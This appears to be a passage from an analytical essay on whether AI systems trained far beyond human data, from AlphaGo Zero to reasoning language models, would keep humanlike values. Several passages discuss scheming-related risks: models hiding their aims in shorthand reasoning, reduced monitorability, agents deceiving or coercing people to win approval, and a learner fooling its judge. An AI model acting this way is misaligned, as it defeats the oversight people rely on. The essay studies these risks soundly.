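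The token-swapping experiments also suggest that the gains from training don't depend on alien reasoning, at least in small models. A base model recovered most of those gains by borrowing one word in 25 from the trained model, and it already ranked most of the borrowed words highly.

Shorthand can still hide a model's aims from the people checking it, and monitoring can fail for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

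### What these measurements leave out

The models in these experiments had 1 to 32 billion parameters, the documented RL runs lasted a few hundred steps, and most of the tests used mathematics problems. Divergence was still rising at the end of the one run that the Qwen team tracked over time, so the figures can't show how far much longer training would move a model from its base.

Rare behaviour, such as the earlier example of copying to a stranger's server, would also barely change any of these measures, because they are based on typical answers to ordinary test questions.

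A finished product may be further from its base model than RL alone would move it. In the experiments by the Qwen team and by Zhang and colleagues, RL started directly from the base model. Commercial developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations first, and that step moved models furthest in the direct comparisons. Outside researchers can't measure the total distance for the most capable models because their developers haven't released the base models.

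## Systems that learned with little or no human data

Every model in those experiments started from human text, so none of them shows what training on results can do alone. Some game-playing programs learned from results alone, without seeing a human game, and play far better than any person. They are the best evidence for premise 2, that far-superhuman capability must come from optimising for outcomes, and for premise 3, that gaining it moves a policy away from human data.

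### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from people. Its developers trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it with reinforcement learning. They trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from a given position. During a game, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to explore possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones.

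In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It had a single network, with random weights at the start, that both suggested moves and forecast the winner. The program played against itself and ran a search in every position. Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the team trained the network to minimise

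$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ is the probability the search gave move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's own probability for that move. The full formula also has a small term that discourages large weights. The second term is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, with the search's move probabilities as the target instead of human text. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned its moves by imitation, using its own search as a stronger player to imitate. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

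After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days and ranked the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Notable result | Elo rating |
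|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | | 3,055 |

These results support premise 2. The team also trained a network of the same design solely to predict human moves, and the self-taught program overtook it within a day. But AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far better than any professional. Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero doesn't show exactly how much the human games limited it, because Master also used hand-designed features.

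The last row matters for premise 3 because it shows that search during play added more than 2,000 Elo points without any change to the trained policy. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan.

### How far AlphaGo Zero moved from human play

Silver and colleagues tested their networks on games between human professionals. They counted how often each network's first choice matched the professional's move, and measured its error in predicting the winner.

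| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, as expected from premise 3. The team suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

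The difference is surprisingly small, though. On a board with 361 points, a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time. The stronger of the two self-taught networks also agreed with professionals more often than the weaker one did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if networks drifted steadily away from human play as they improved. This isn't a clean test, because the stronger network was both larger and trained for longer. The self-taught networks were also better than the network trained on human games at predicting who would win human games. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the reported errors are clear.) That comparison slightly favours the self-taught networks, because the team gave prediction of the winner very little weight when training the other network.

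Much of what experts do in Go is evidently a response to the game itself, so any strong player will rediscover it. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was grabbing stones like a beginner. It went on to discover the standard corner sequences of professional play, and later dropped some of them for variations that nobody knew. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn early.

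This doesn't imply that a self-taught system would also rediscover human values. Self-play corrects bad moves because they lose games. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, no observation corrects a goal in the same way.

### Move 37

AlphaGo had already made its most famous inhuman move while it still depended on human games. In the second game against Lee, it played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly have considered playing. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. It completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge unique to machines.

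The search rule shows how a program that knows a move is so unusual can still find it. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the continuations tried so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and $P(a)$ is 1 in 10,000. Before the search has tried the move, the second term is worth 0.01 after 10,000 tries and 0.1 after a million, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A human prior therefore makes the search slow to consider a strange move, but it never rules the move out. Once the search has tried it, the results increasingly determine whether to try it again.

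An imitator might have played move 37 by luck, but it would have had no basis for choosing it over the many other moves that people would rarely play there, most of which are bad. AlphaGo could distinguish it from the bad ones because it searched ahead and had a value network trained on the results of games. This is good evidence for premise 2 as a claim about search.

The 1-in-10,000 probability is less impressive as a measure of how far the move was from human play. Under the formula for the least distance that success requires, always playing such a move is a shift of 9.2 nats in that position. This is only twice the shift needed to make a language model always open with a word it previously chose 1 per cent of the time.

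### Keeping a human anchor

AlphaGo Zero's developers wanted only strength. Other researchers have tried to build programs that play well and still play like people, by penalising moves that people would be unlikely to make. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, began with networks that imitate human players of chess and Go, then added a tree search. The constant $c$ in the search rule acts as the strength of the anchor. A high value keeps the search close to the imitation network, and a low value lets it follow its own estimates. This table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted:

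| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search with the best anchor | Search with the weakest anchor tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the programs both stronger and more humanlike. With some settings, they won more than 90 per cent of games against a program trained only by imitation and still predicted human moves better than it did. This is probably because good players think ahead, which a network trained only to copy their moves does badly. In chess, prediction improved most for the strongest players' moves. When the anchor was too weak, the programs became less humanlike. Premise 3 therefore fails up to a moderate amount of search and holds once the anchor is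 too weak.

None of these systems was superhuman. The strongest chess imitation model is rated hundreds of points below the people it copies, and the search mainly helped close that gap. The team never tested the chess and Go programs against human opponents.

They also studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their moves at the same time, and nobody gets far without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. Here the researchers used an explicit KL penalty. When the search has run for long enough, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

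$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau$ is the human imitation policy, $Q(a)$ is the average score expected from the action, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the anchor. This is the same formula as for a language model trained with a KL penalty. If one action is worth 0.01 more than another, a strong anchor of $\lambda = 0.1$ makes it only about 11 per cent more likely relative to the human policy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it becomes about 22,000 times more likely.

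With the strong anchor, the program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation policy. With the weak anchor, it scored about 5 per cent higher than a search with no anchor and predicted human moves about 6 per cent better. So keeping a weak human anchor made sense even if winning was the only goal.

### Where inhuman play loses

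*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the anchor during training as well. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, with every player drawn towards the human policy, some strongly and some weakly. Diplodocus thus learned to expect mostly humanlike opponents. It used a weak anchor when choosing its own moves, so it could exploit what it had learned about people without copying their mistakes.

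The team then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program. With seven players, an equal share of the points would be 14.3 per cent.

| Player | Use of human data | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger anchor throughout training | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
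| Highest-ranked human | | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker anchor throughout training | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues say these margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players. It played at least as well as the experts in this group, which makes it strong but not clearly superhuman. Three expert players who reviewed anonymised games each named one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest and also as the most humanlike. They agreed on little else, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and another calling it "exceptional".

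DORA, which learned seven-player Diplomacy entirely from self-play, is the most informative failure. The same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a good enough strategy won't lose on average whatever the opponent does, so a program can ignore how people play. With seven players who need one another's help, there may be endless workable conventions for signalling an alliance, and people use only a few. DORA learned conventions that only copies of itself understood. The reviewers complained that it attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't expect anyone to hold a grudge.

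Another of the team's agents, DNVI, is directly relevant to premise 3. It started from networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play with no anchor, and became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In games among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15 per cent, against 13 for DORA and 28 to 29 for the two versions of Diplodocus. Starting from human data was not enough to keep the policy humanlike, which is what Byrnes would expect of a language model after enough RL. But in this game the drift made the agent weaker, because playing Diplomacy well depends partly on understanding people. Much paid work, such as negotiating or teaching, also depends partly on understanding people.

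### Whether inhuman play stays inhuman

People may be able to learn strategies that no person has used. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero applies a generic version of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, shogi and Go, without adding specialist knowledge of the games.

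The researchers looked for directions in the activity of AlphaZero's chess network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction, which they called a concept, only if another program could learn it from examples and if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. They then found positions that illustrated each concept and gave them as puzzles to four grandmasters, all rated above 2600. The grandmasters first solved one set without help, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts.

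| Grandmaster | Agreed with AlphaZero before | Agreed with AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 52 after, and the fourth player solved only one more than before. The study had no group that practised without the analysis, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The filter also favoured concepts that another program could learn quickly. People can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the study can't show how much remains beyond them.

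The concepts look more like new combinations of known ideas than alien thought. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to threaten a knight, which tempts the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. Provoking a pawn like this is an old idea, but here the weakness it creates makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another puzzle, AlphaZero advances a pawn that shelters its own king, against the usual advice, because the position justifies it. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn which ideas belong in which positions and stop considering the others, whereas AlphaZero never acquired those habits. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters often kept to their habits, mentioning AlphaZero's move in their notes and then playing something else.

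A similar change seems to have happened across professional Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professionals played novel moves more often after superhuman programs appeared, and that these moves tended to be good. Players presumably copied some of them from the programs. The distribution of human play has moved closer to that of the programs, and a network trained on recent games might well assign move 37 a higher probability than AlphaGo did. A policy's distance from human data can therefore shrink even if the policy stays the same.

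### From self-play to language models

DeepSeek borrowed the "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero from these programs. The company trained a base model with RL on problems with checkable answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its researchers thought that human ways of solving problems might limit what the model explored. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent, and its solutions became longer and began to include checks and second attempts. They were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added some readable demonstrations and a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance.

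DeepSeek-R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero less than its name suggests. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a model trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text. It skipped one stage of imitation, which is much smaller than pretraining. It is closer to AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then learned from its own. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a language model can learn to reason at length without demonstrations, but pretraining on human text still supplied the language, the mathematics and probably the habit of checking its work. Nobody has yet trained a network from random weights to general abilities by RL alone, and Byrnes says he would "definitely" be confused if such a network turned out not to be ruthless.

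In "Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from what happens when they act. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, these agents would use internal simulations, called world models, to predict the consequences of their actions, and would keep adapting for months or years. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a wonderful shortcut, and a system that learns for itself to a renewable source that never runs out, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

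Byrnes also expects superintelligence to come from agents of roughly this kind, but he objects on safety grounds. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could adjust an agent's rewards when its behaviour worries or displeases them. Byrnes answers that the agent would then learn to produce signs of human satisfaction by any means that worked, including deception and force. He considers this an unsolved technical problem that the proposal passes over too quickly. AlphaGo Zero does not help settle the dispute, because it was rewarded for winning, which was all its developers wanted from it.

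Investors have taken the capability forecast seriously. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, registered in November 2025 and was soon negotiating a first investment of about a billion dollars, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it was valued at $5 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, described its plan as building superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing breakthroughs. The company gave six new recruits the title of "cofounder", although none of them had founded it (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*). The valuation reflects investors' hopes, but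 the main evidence that the approach can work still comes from games.

### What a game provides

Go gives a learning program several advantages that most work does not, starting with an exact simulator. AlphaGo Zero's search relied on perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves. It used 1,600 simulations to choose each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts 200 moves, its 4.9 million practice games required about 1.6 trillion simulations. A program learning to run companies could not practice on 4.9 million real ones, and a simulated economy would teach it to exploit the simulator's mistakes along with the real opportunities. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learned its own model of each game instead of receiving the rules, so its search did not need an exact simulator. But it could still play as many games as its developers had the computing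 power to run, and learn the true result of each.

Scoring a Go game also takes little computation and gives an exact result, though the usual human rules had to be changed first. Human players stop when they agree whose territory is whose, and their rules don't give a clear score if a game ends before the boundaries are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with a stricter scoring system that a computer can apply to any position. This substitution is harmless in Go, but success in medicine or management may depend mostly on human agreement, and a developer who replaces that agreement with something a computer can score has changed the goal.

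Self-play also provides problems of the right difficulty. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was. Developers of language models have to keep finding suitable problems, and no similar process automatically supplies slightly harder ones in medicine.

Formal mathematics comes closest to these conditions outside games. Lean needs little computation to check a proof, and a system can attempt as many proofs as its developers will pay for. This may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly on the Erdős problems. But the systems that succeeded started from human text. People also chose the questions, and checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is worth proving.

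## Students who surpass their teachers, and cumulative culture

Humanity invented writing, science and industry without the exact rules and exact score that AlphaGo Zero had. Byrnes cites these inventions as evidence of the limits of imitation. But each generation learned mostly by copying earlier ones, and people still came to know far more than the earlier generations had. Copying plus something else can therefore take a population far beyond the data it started with. Research on human culture explains fairly precisely what else is needed, and some of its ideas have counterparts in experiments on machines.

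### How imperfect copies add up

Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for the process in which people copy an improvement faithfully enough to keep it until someone adds the next. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, for example, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools and four kinds of wood. Probably no one could work all this out alone. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) reviews a book in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits humanity's success to such accumulated products rather than to individual intelligence.

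Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built on earlier models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson to work out when copying leads to improvement and when it leads to loss. Suppose $N$ people make fishing nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net maker. Most do worse than she did, typically by an amount $a$. But their attempts vary, with a spread of $b$, so a few surpass her by luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

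$$\Delta \bar z = -a + b\,(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The formula comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The best of $N$ draws from it lies on average $b\ln N$ above the mean. Copies of that person typically fall short by $a$, but the long tail puts their mean $b\varepsilon$ above the typical copy. Adding these terms gives the change.

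Skill grows only if the population exceeds $e^{a/b-\varepsilon}$:

| Copying loss divided by spread ($a/b$) | Population above which skill grows |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 615 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

More variation between learners lowers the threshold. If $a/b$ starts at 7 and the spread doubles while the loss stays the same, the threshold falls from 615 people to 19.

Everyone in this model imitates others, usually poorly. Skill improves because people make many different attempts and the next generation copies the best one. Majority voting among sources would do nearly the opposite, since it would discard the one attempt that was better than all the others.

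Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At one site, the ratio of stone to bone tools was 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and 15 to 1 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared, while stone tools improved a little. The model can produce both trends. If $b$ is 1 and the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a copying loss of 8 goes from gaining 0.87 per generation to losing 0.51. A skill with a copying loss of 5 keeps improving, but by 2.49 per generation instead of 3.87.

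### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the result depends on everyone copying the best person. In their simulations, population size made no difference if children copied only a parent or if everyone copied the most common behaviour. If learners copied someone at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. They cited ethnographic studies in which parents were the main teachers in small societies. They also questioned whether lower skill leads to simpler tools. A group whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 might practise more, trade more or accept the smaller catch, rather than switch to hand lines.

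In reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, pointed to an extension already in the 2004 paper. If learners copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole change is multiplied by $p$:

$$\Delta \bar z = p\,\big[-a + b\,(\varepsilon + \ln N)\big]$$

Change slows, but the population threshold stays the same as long as $p$ is above zero. They also cited evidence that children first learn from their parents and later copy more successful people, as when Aka foragers learn from great hunters. The extension generously assumes that children copy their parents with no average loss. If children lose some skill when copying their parents, the threshold rises and a little copying of the best may not be enough.

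The field evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* cites a review in which more than two thirds of the tests failed to support the hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population density did. Henrich and his co-authors answer that census figures are the wrong measure, because the theory concerns the number of people who share information. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* adds that models in this field define complexity in several ways. Vaesen and colleagues published a further rebuttal in November 2016, so the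 exchange did not end in agreement.

The two sides disagree about how much population size explains, but in both sides' models, a population whose members copy only their parents does not build up skill, however large it is. That part of the theory is more relevant here. A language model in pretraining is closer to this case than to the net makers, because it learns from good and bad writers alike in proportion to how much they wrote.

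### Generations of models

Researchers have tried the same thing with models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one, without selecting any of it. Rare content disappeared first, and later the text became nonsense, a decline they call model collapse. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

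A simple calculation shows why variety is lost first. Suppose each generation takes 100 samples from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and passes on only the new curve. The expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each generation, to 37 per cent of the original after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500. In Henrich's terms, copying without selection adds no skill and also removes the variation that selection would need.

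Later work suggests that model collapse is avoidable. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the original human data instead of replacing the old data with the new, and errors stopped growing. In a simple regression model, errors can never exceed about 1.64 times their initial level under this approach. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that selecting synthetic examples with even an imperfect checker could prevent the decline. Selection can also improve a model, whereas keeping old data only preserves what it has already learned. Developers already rely on selection, as DeepSeek did when it filtered the examples for R1.

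Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, produced something closer to cumulative culture. Their agents learned by RL to memorise sequences and to find goals in the right order, among other tasks. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation but also had to explore for itself. When training balanced the two, successive generations improved on one another and outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This supports the idea that copying and individual discovery work better together than either alone. But the tasks were tiny and the reward always showed which attempts had succeeded, so we can't infer from the experiment what would happen in fields where nobody can score the results.

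### Strong students of weak teachers

A student can also surpass its teacher without any selection, if it already knows more than the teacher can express. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

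On language tasks, the student recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap when an extra term in the loss reinforced its confident answers, even when they disagreed with the teacher's. With ordinary fine-tuning, it recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer.

Charikar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition for such gains. Suppose that the student can represent the truth $f^\star$, that the functions it can learn form a convex set, and that it picks the one closest to the teacher's answers $f_w$. Then the function it learns, $f_s$, satisfies

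$$\lVert f_s - f^\star\rVert^2 \le \lVert f_w - f^\star\rVert^2 - \lVert f_s - f_w\rVert^2$$

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's squared error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student gains because it cannot reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. A student flexible enough to copy every mistake gains nothing, which may be why Burns and colleagues found that training for too long made their students worse. Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that the effect can occur in networks far simpler than GPT-4 if training stops early, though the gain has limits.

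This shows that students can outdo their teachers, but it is little evidence that AI can go far beyond human data. GPT-4's advantage came from pretraining on text by people who could do these tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out, because pretraining data contain no examples of them. A chain of students would need a new source of knowledge at each step to keep improving.

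### The sealed box

Byrnes's main thought experiment removes every such outside source. Millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes thinks, for two separate reasons, that language models as we know them could not make progress in that time comparable to humanity's since 30,000 BC.

One concerns where new knowledge would be stored. In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors, but a model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. Its weights don't change as it reads, so it has to process the textbook "with fresh eyes" every time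 it produces a token. A person would need weeks with the same book, but her brain would change as she studied.

A commenter replied that a model can write down its conclusions and read them back in, which allows more steps of thought than the model has layers. RL could teach it to write notes suited to how it reads, and to try another explanation when one fails. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook. The commenter also made the more practical point that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since models already know the relevant fields and many easy improvements remain.

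Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes pointed out that mathematicians in early 2026 had not seen models invent useful new conceptual frameworks. The unit distance proof in May weakens that evidence a little, although its main tools came from an established field.

Developers could also let the weights change. One commenter mentioned a method Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network quickly turns a document into an update to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. Two people at Anthropic are more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, chief executive Dario Amodei has said there is some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

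Levoso blames such failures on poor imitation and thinks the interesting question is whether a model could imitate whatever process people use to invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes doubts that it could, for the reason he gave about Joe and category theory, and he thinks the diaries of a thousand such learners wouldn't help.

### Who decides which ideas to keep

Byrnes's other reason would apply even if models could update their weights. Something would still have to decide which new ideas go into the weights. If the models keep whatever seems right, their mistakes will compound, which is also his objection to training a model on its own best work. The selection therefore needs a ground truth, which the net makers in Henrich's model have because they can see who catches the most fish.

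As a rough example, suppose 1,000 models each propose an idea, the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the one that looks best. A perfect judge would pick an idea about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the judge's scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality, the chosen idea is only about $3.2r$ standard deviations above average. If an idea loses one standard deviation of quality when it is passed on, progress in one round requires a correlation of only about 0.31, so even a quite unreliable judge would be enough.

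But at that correlation, the chosen idea is one standard deviation better than average and about three standard deviations more appealing for the wrong reasons. The judge's mistakes tend to cancel out if they change at random from round to round, but they accumulate if the judge makes the same ones every time. A commenter who drew this distinction agreed that models would make some systematic mistakes, but suggested that a later model might be wise enough to notice and correct them, and might then keep getting wiser.

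Existing evidence is mildly discouraging for models that only pass text to one another. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez et al., 2024), chains of language models rewrote or continued each other's texts. Properties such as toxicity and positivity drifted towards typical levels, especially when the instructions were open-ended. However, these chains had no judge and no way to test anything. A box with a proof checker would have an excellent ground truth for mathematics, and a good virtual world could provide one for some engineering, but it is much less clear what would provide one for political theory.

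Byrnes goes further and says that a ground truth "basically amounts to an objective function", and that a system which learns from it for long enough will pursue it ruthlessly as the influence of pretraining fades. This doesn't follow from the need for selection alone. People can use the size of the catch to decide which nets to copy, but that doesn't determine whether they fish to feed their children or to impress the neighbours. One commenter made the related point that individuals set themselves goals that serve their existing values, get better at reaching them, and often notice when reaching them no longer serves those values. A model could likewise check new lessons against its own character before keeping them.

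Such a check works only while the model doing the checking still has a sound character. Byrnes objects that training a model's character relies on links the model learned from human text, for instance that people who promise to be honest usually are. The further the weights move from pretraining, the less reason there is to expect those links to hold. A fixed copy of the original model could act as the judge instead, but he expects a capable learner to find ways to fool it.

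### What kept human motives human

Optimists can fairly say that humanity is the only population known to have gone far beyond its data, and that it kept human motives. People today know things that nobody could have explained to a Pleistocene hunter, but they still fall in love, envy their neighbours and worry about their children.

Byrnes accepts all this, but he attributes the progress to goal-directed learning and people's motives to innate social drives. Every child is born with those drives, however much the culture has changed. A language model has no separate source of motives, so if its weights kept changing in a sealed box for centuries, nothing would restore its original character. Human history is therefore good evidence that great knowledge is compatible with human motives, but weak evidence that a model would keep its motives without something to renew them.

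Developers could partly imitate this renewal by training each generation of models from scratch on human text and the discoveries of earlier models, much as people are born with new brains and learn from the books of earlier generations. But human text would make up a shrinking share of the training data, and it might be a poorer source of motives than genes are.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks such comparisons with evolution mislead people about AI. Some safety researchers predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that breaks its alignment, and they cite humanity's rapid rise as a precedent. Pope argues that humans rose so quickly because culture began to preserve what individuals learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost when they died. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes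 one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge would accumulate roughly 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI training has no comparable loss that a new process could fix, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump. A commenter asked why human abilities jumped again long after culture began, which Pope's account doesn't obviously explain.

Pope also argues that human abilities became so general because people kept widening their own "training data", which we sometimes call science. This fits Henrich's account and suggests that models will need new observations to get far beyond us. Pope thinks AI systems might speed up their own progress by gathering and refining their own data. He considers this riskier than other kinds of AI research because a model could drift from human values. But he expects the risk to be manageable, since training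 on an action mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations.

### Models as part of human culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) reject the idea that a model is a student. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking what language models would invent in isolation is like asking what a sealed library would invent. People still build cumulative culture, and models give them a better way to copy one another.

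*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) gives this view some experimental support. The study tested how children, adults and language models would draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. Children usually saw that the teapot would work. The models of the time did worse, apparently because rulers are more closely associated with compasses than teapots are. Those models are long out of date. A system that tests its own attempts at a proof for 72 hours does much more than retrieve what people wrote, so the comparison with a library fits a pretrained model better than the agents of 2026.

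If models do contribute to cumulative culture, Henrich's formula suggests that their numbers will help less than one might expect. Doubling $N$ adds only $0.69b$ to the gain in each generation, and $b$ is close to zero if attempts hardly differ. A million copies of one model share weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so they add much less variety than a million people would. RL can reduce this variety further, as the falling pass@k scores of some trained models suggest.

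## Whether distance from human data weakens humanlike values

A language model has no inborn drives to renew its character, so the character it gets from pretraining and its developer has to survive all later training. Premise 4 is that this character fades as the policy moves away from human data. Capability tests can't show whether this is true, because neither a mathematics score nor a distance in nats shows what a model would do with its abilities.

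### How new learning could dilute a character

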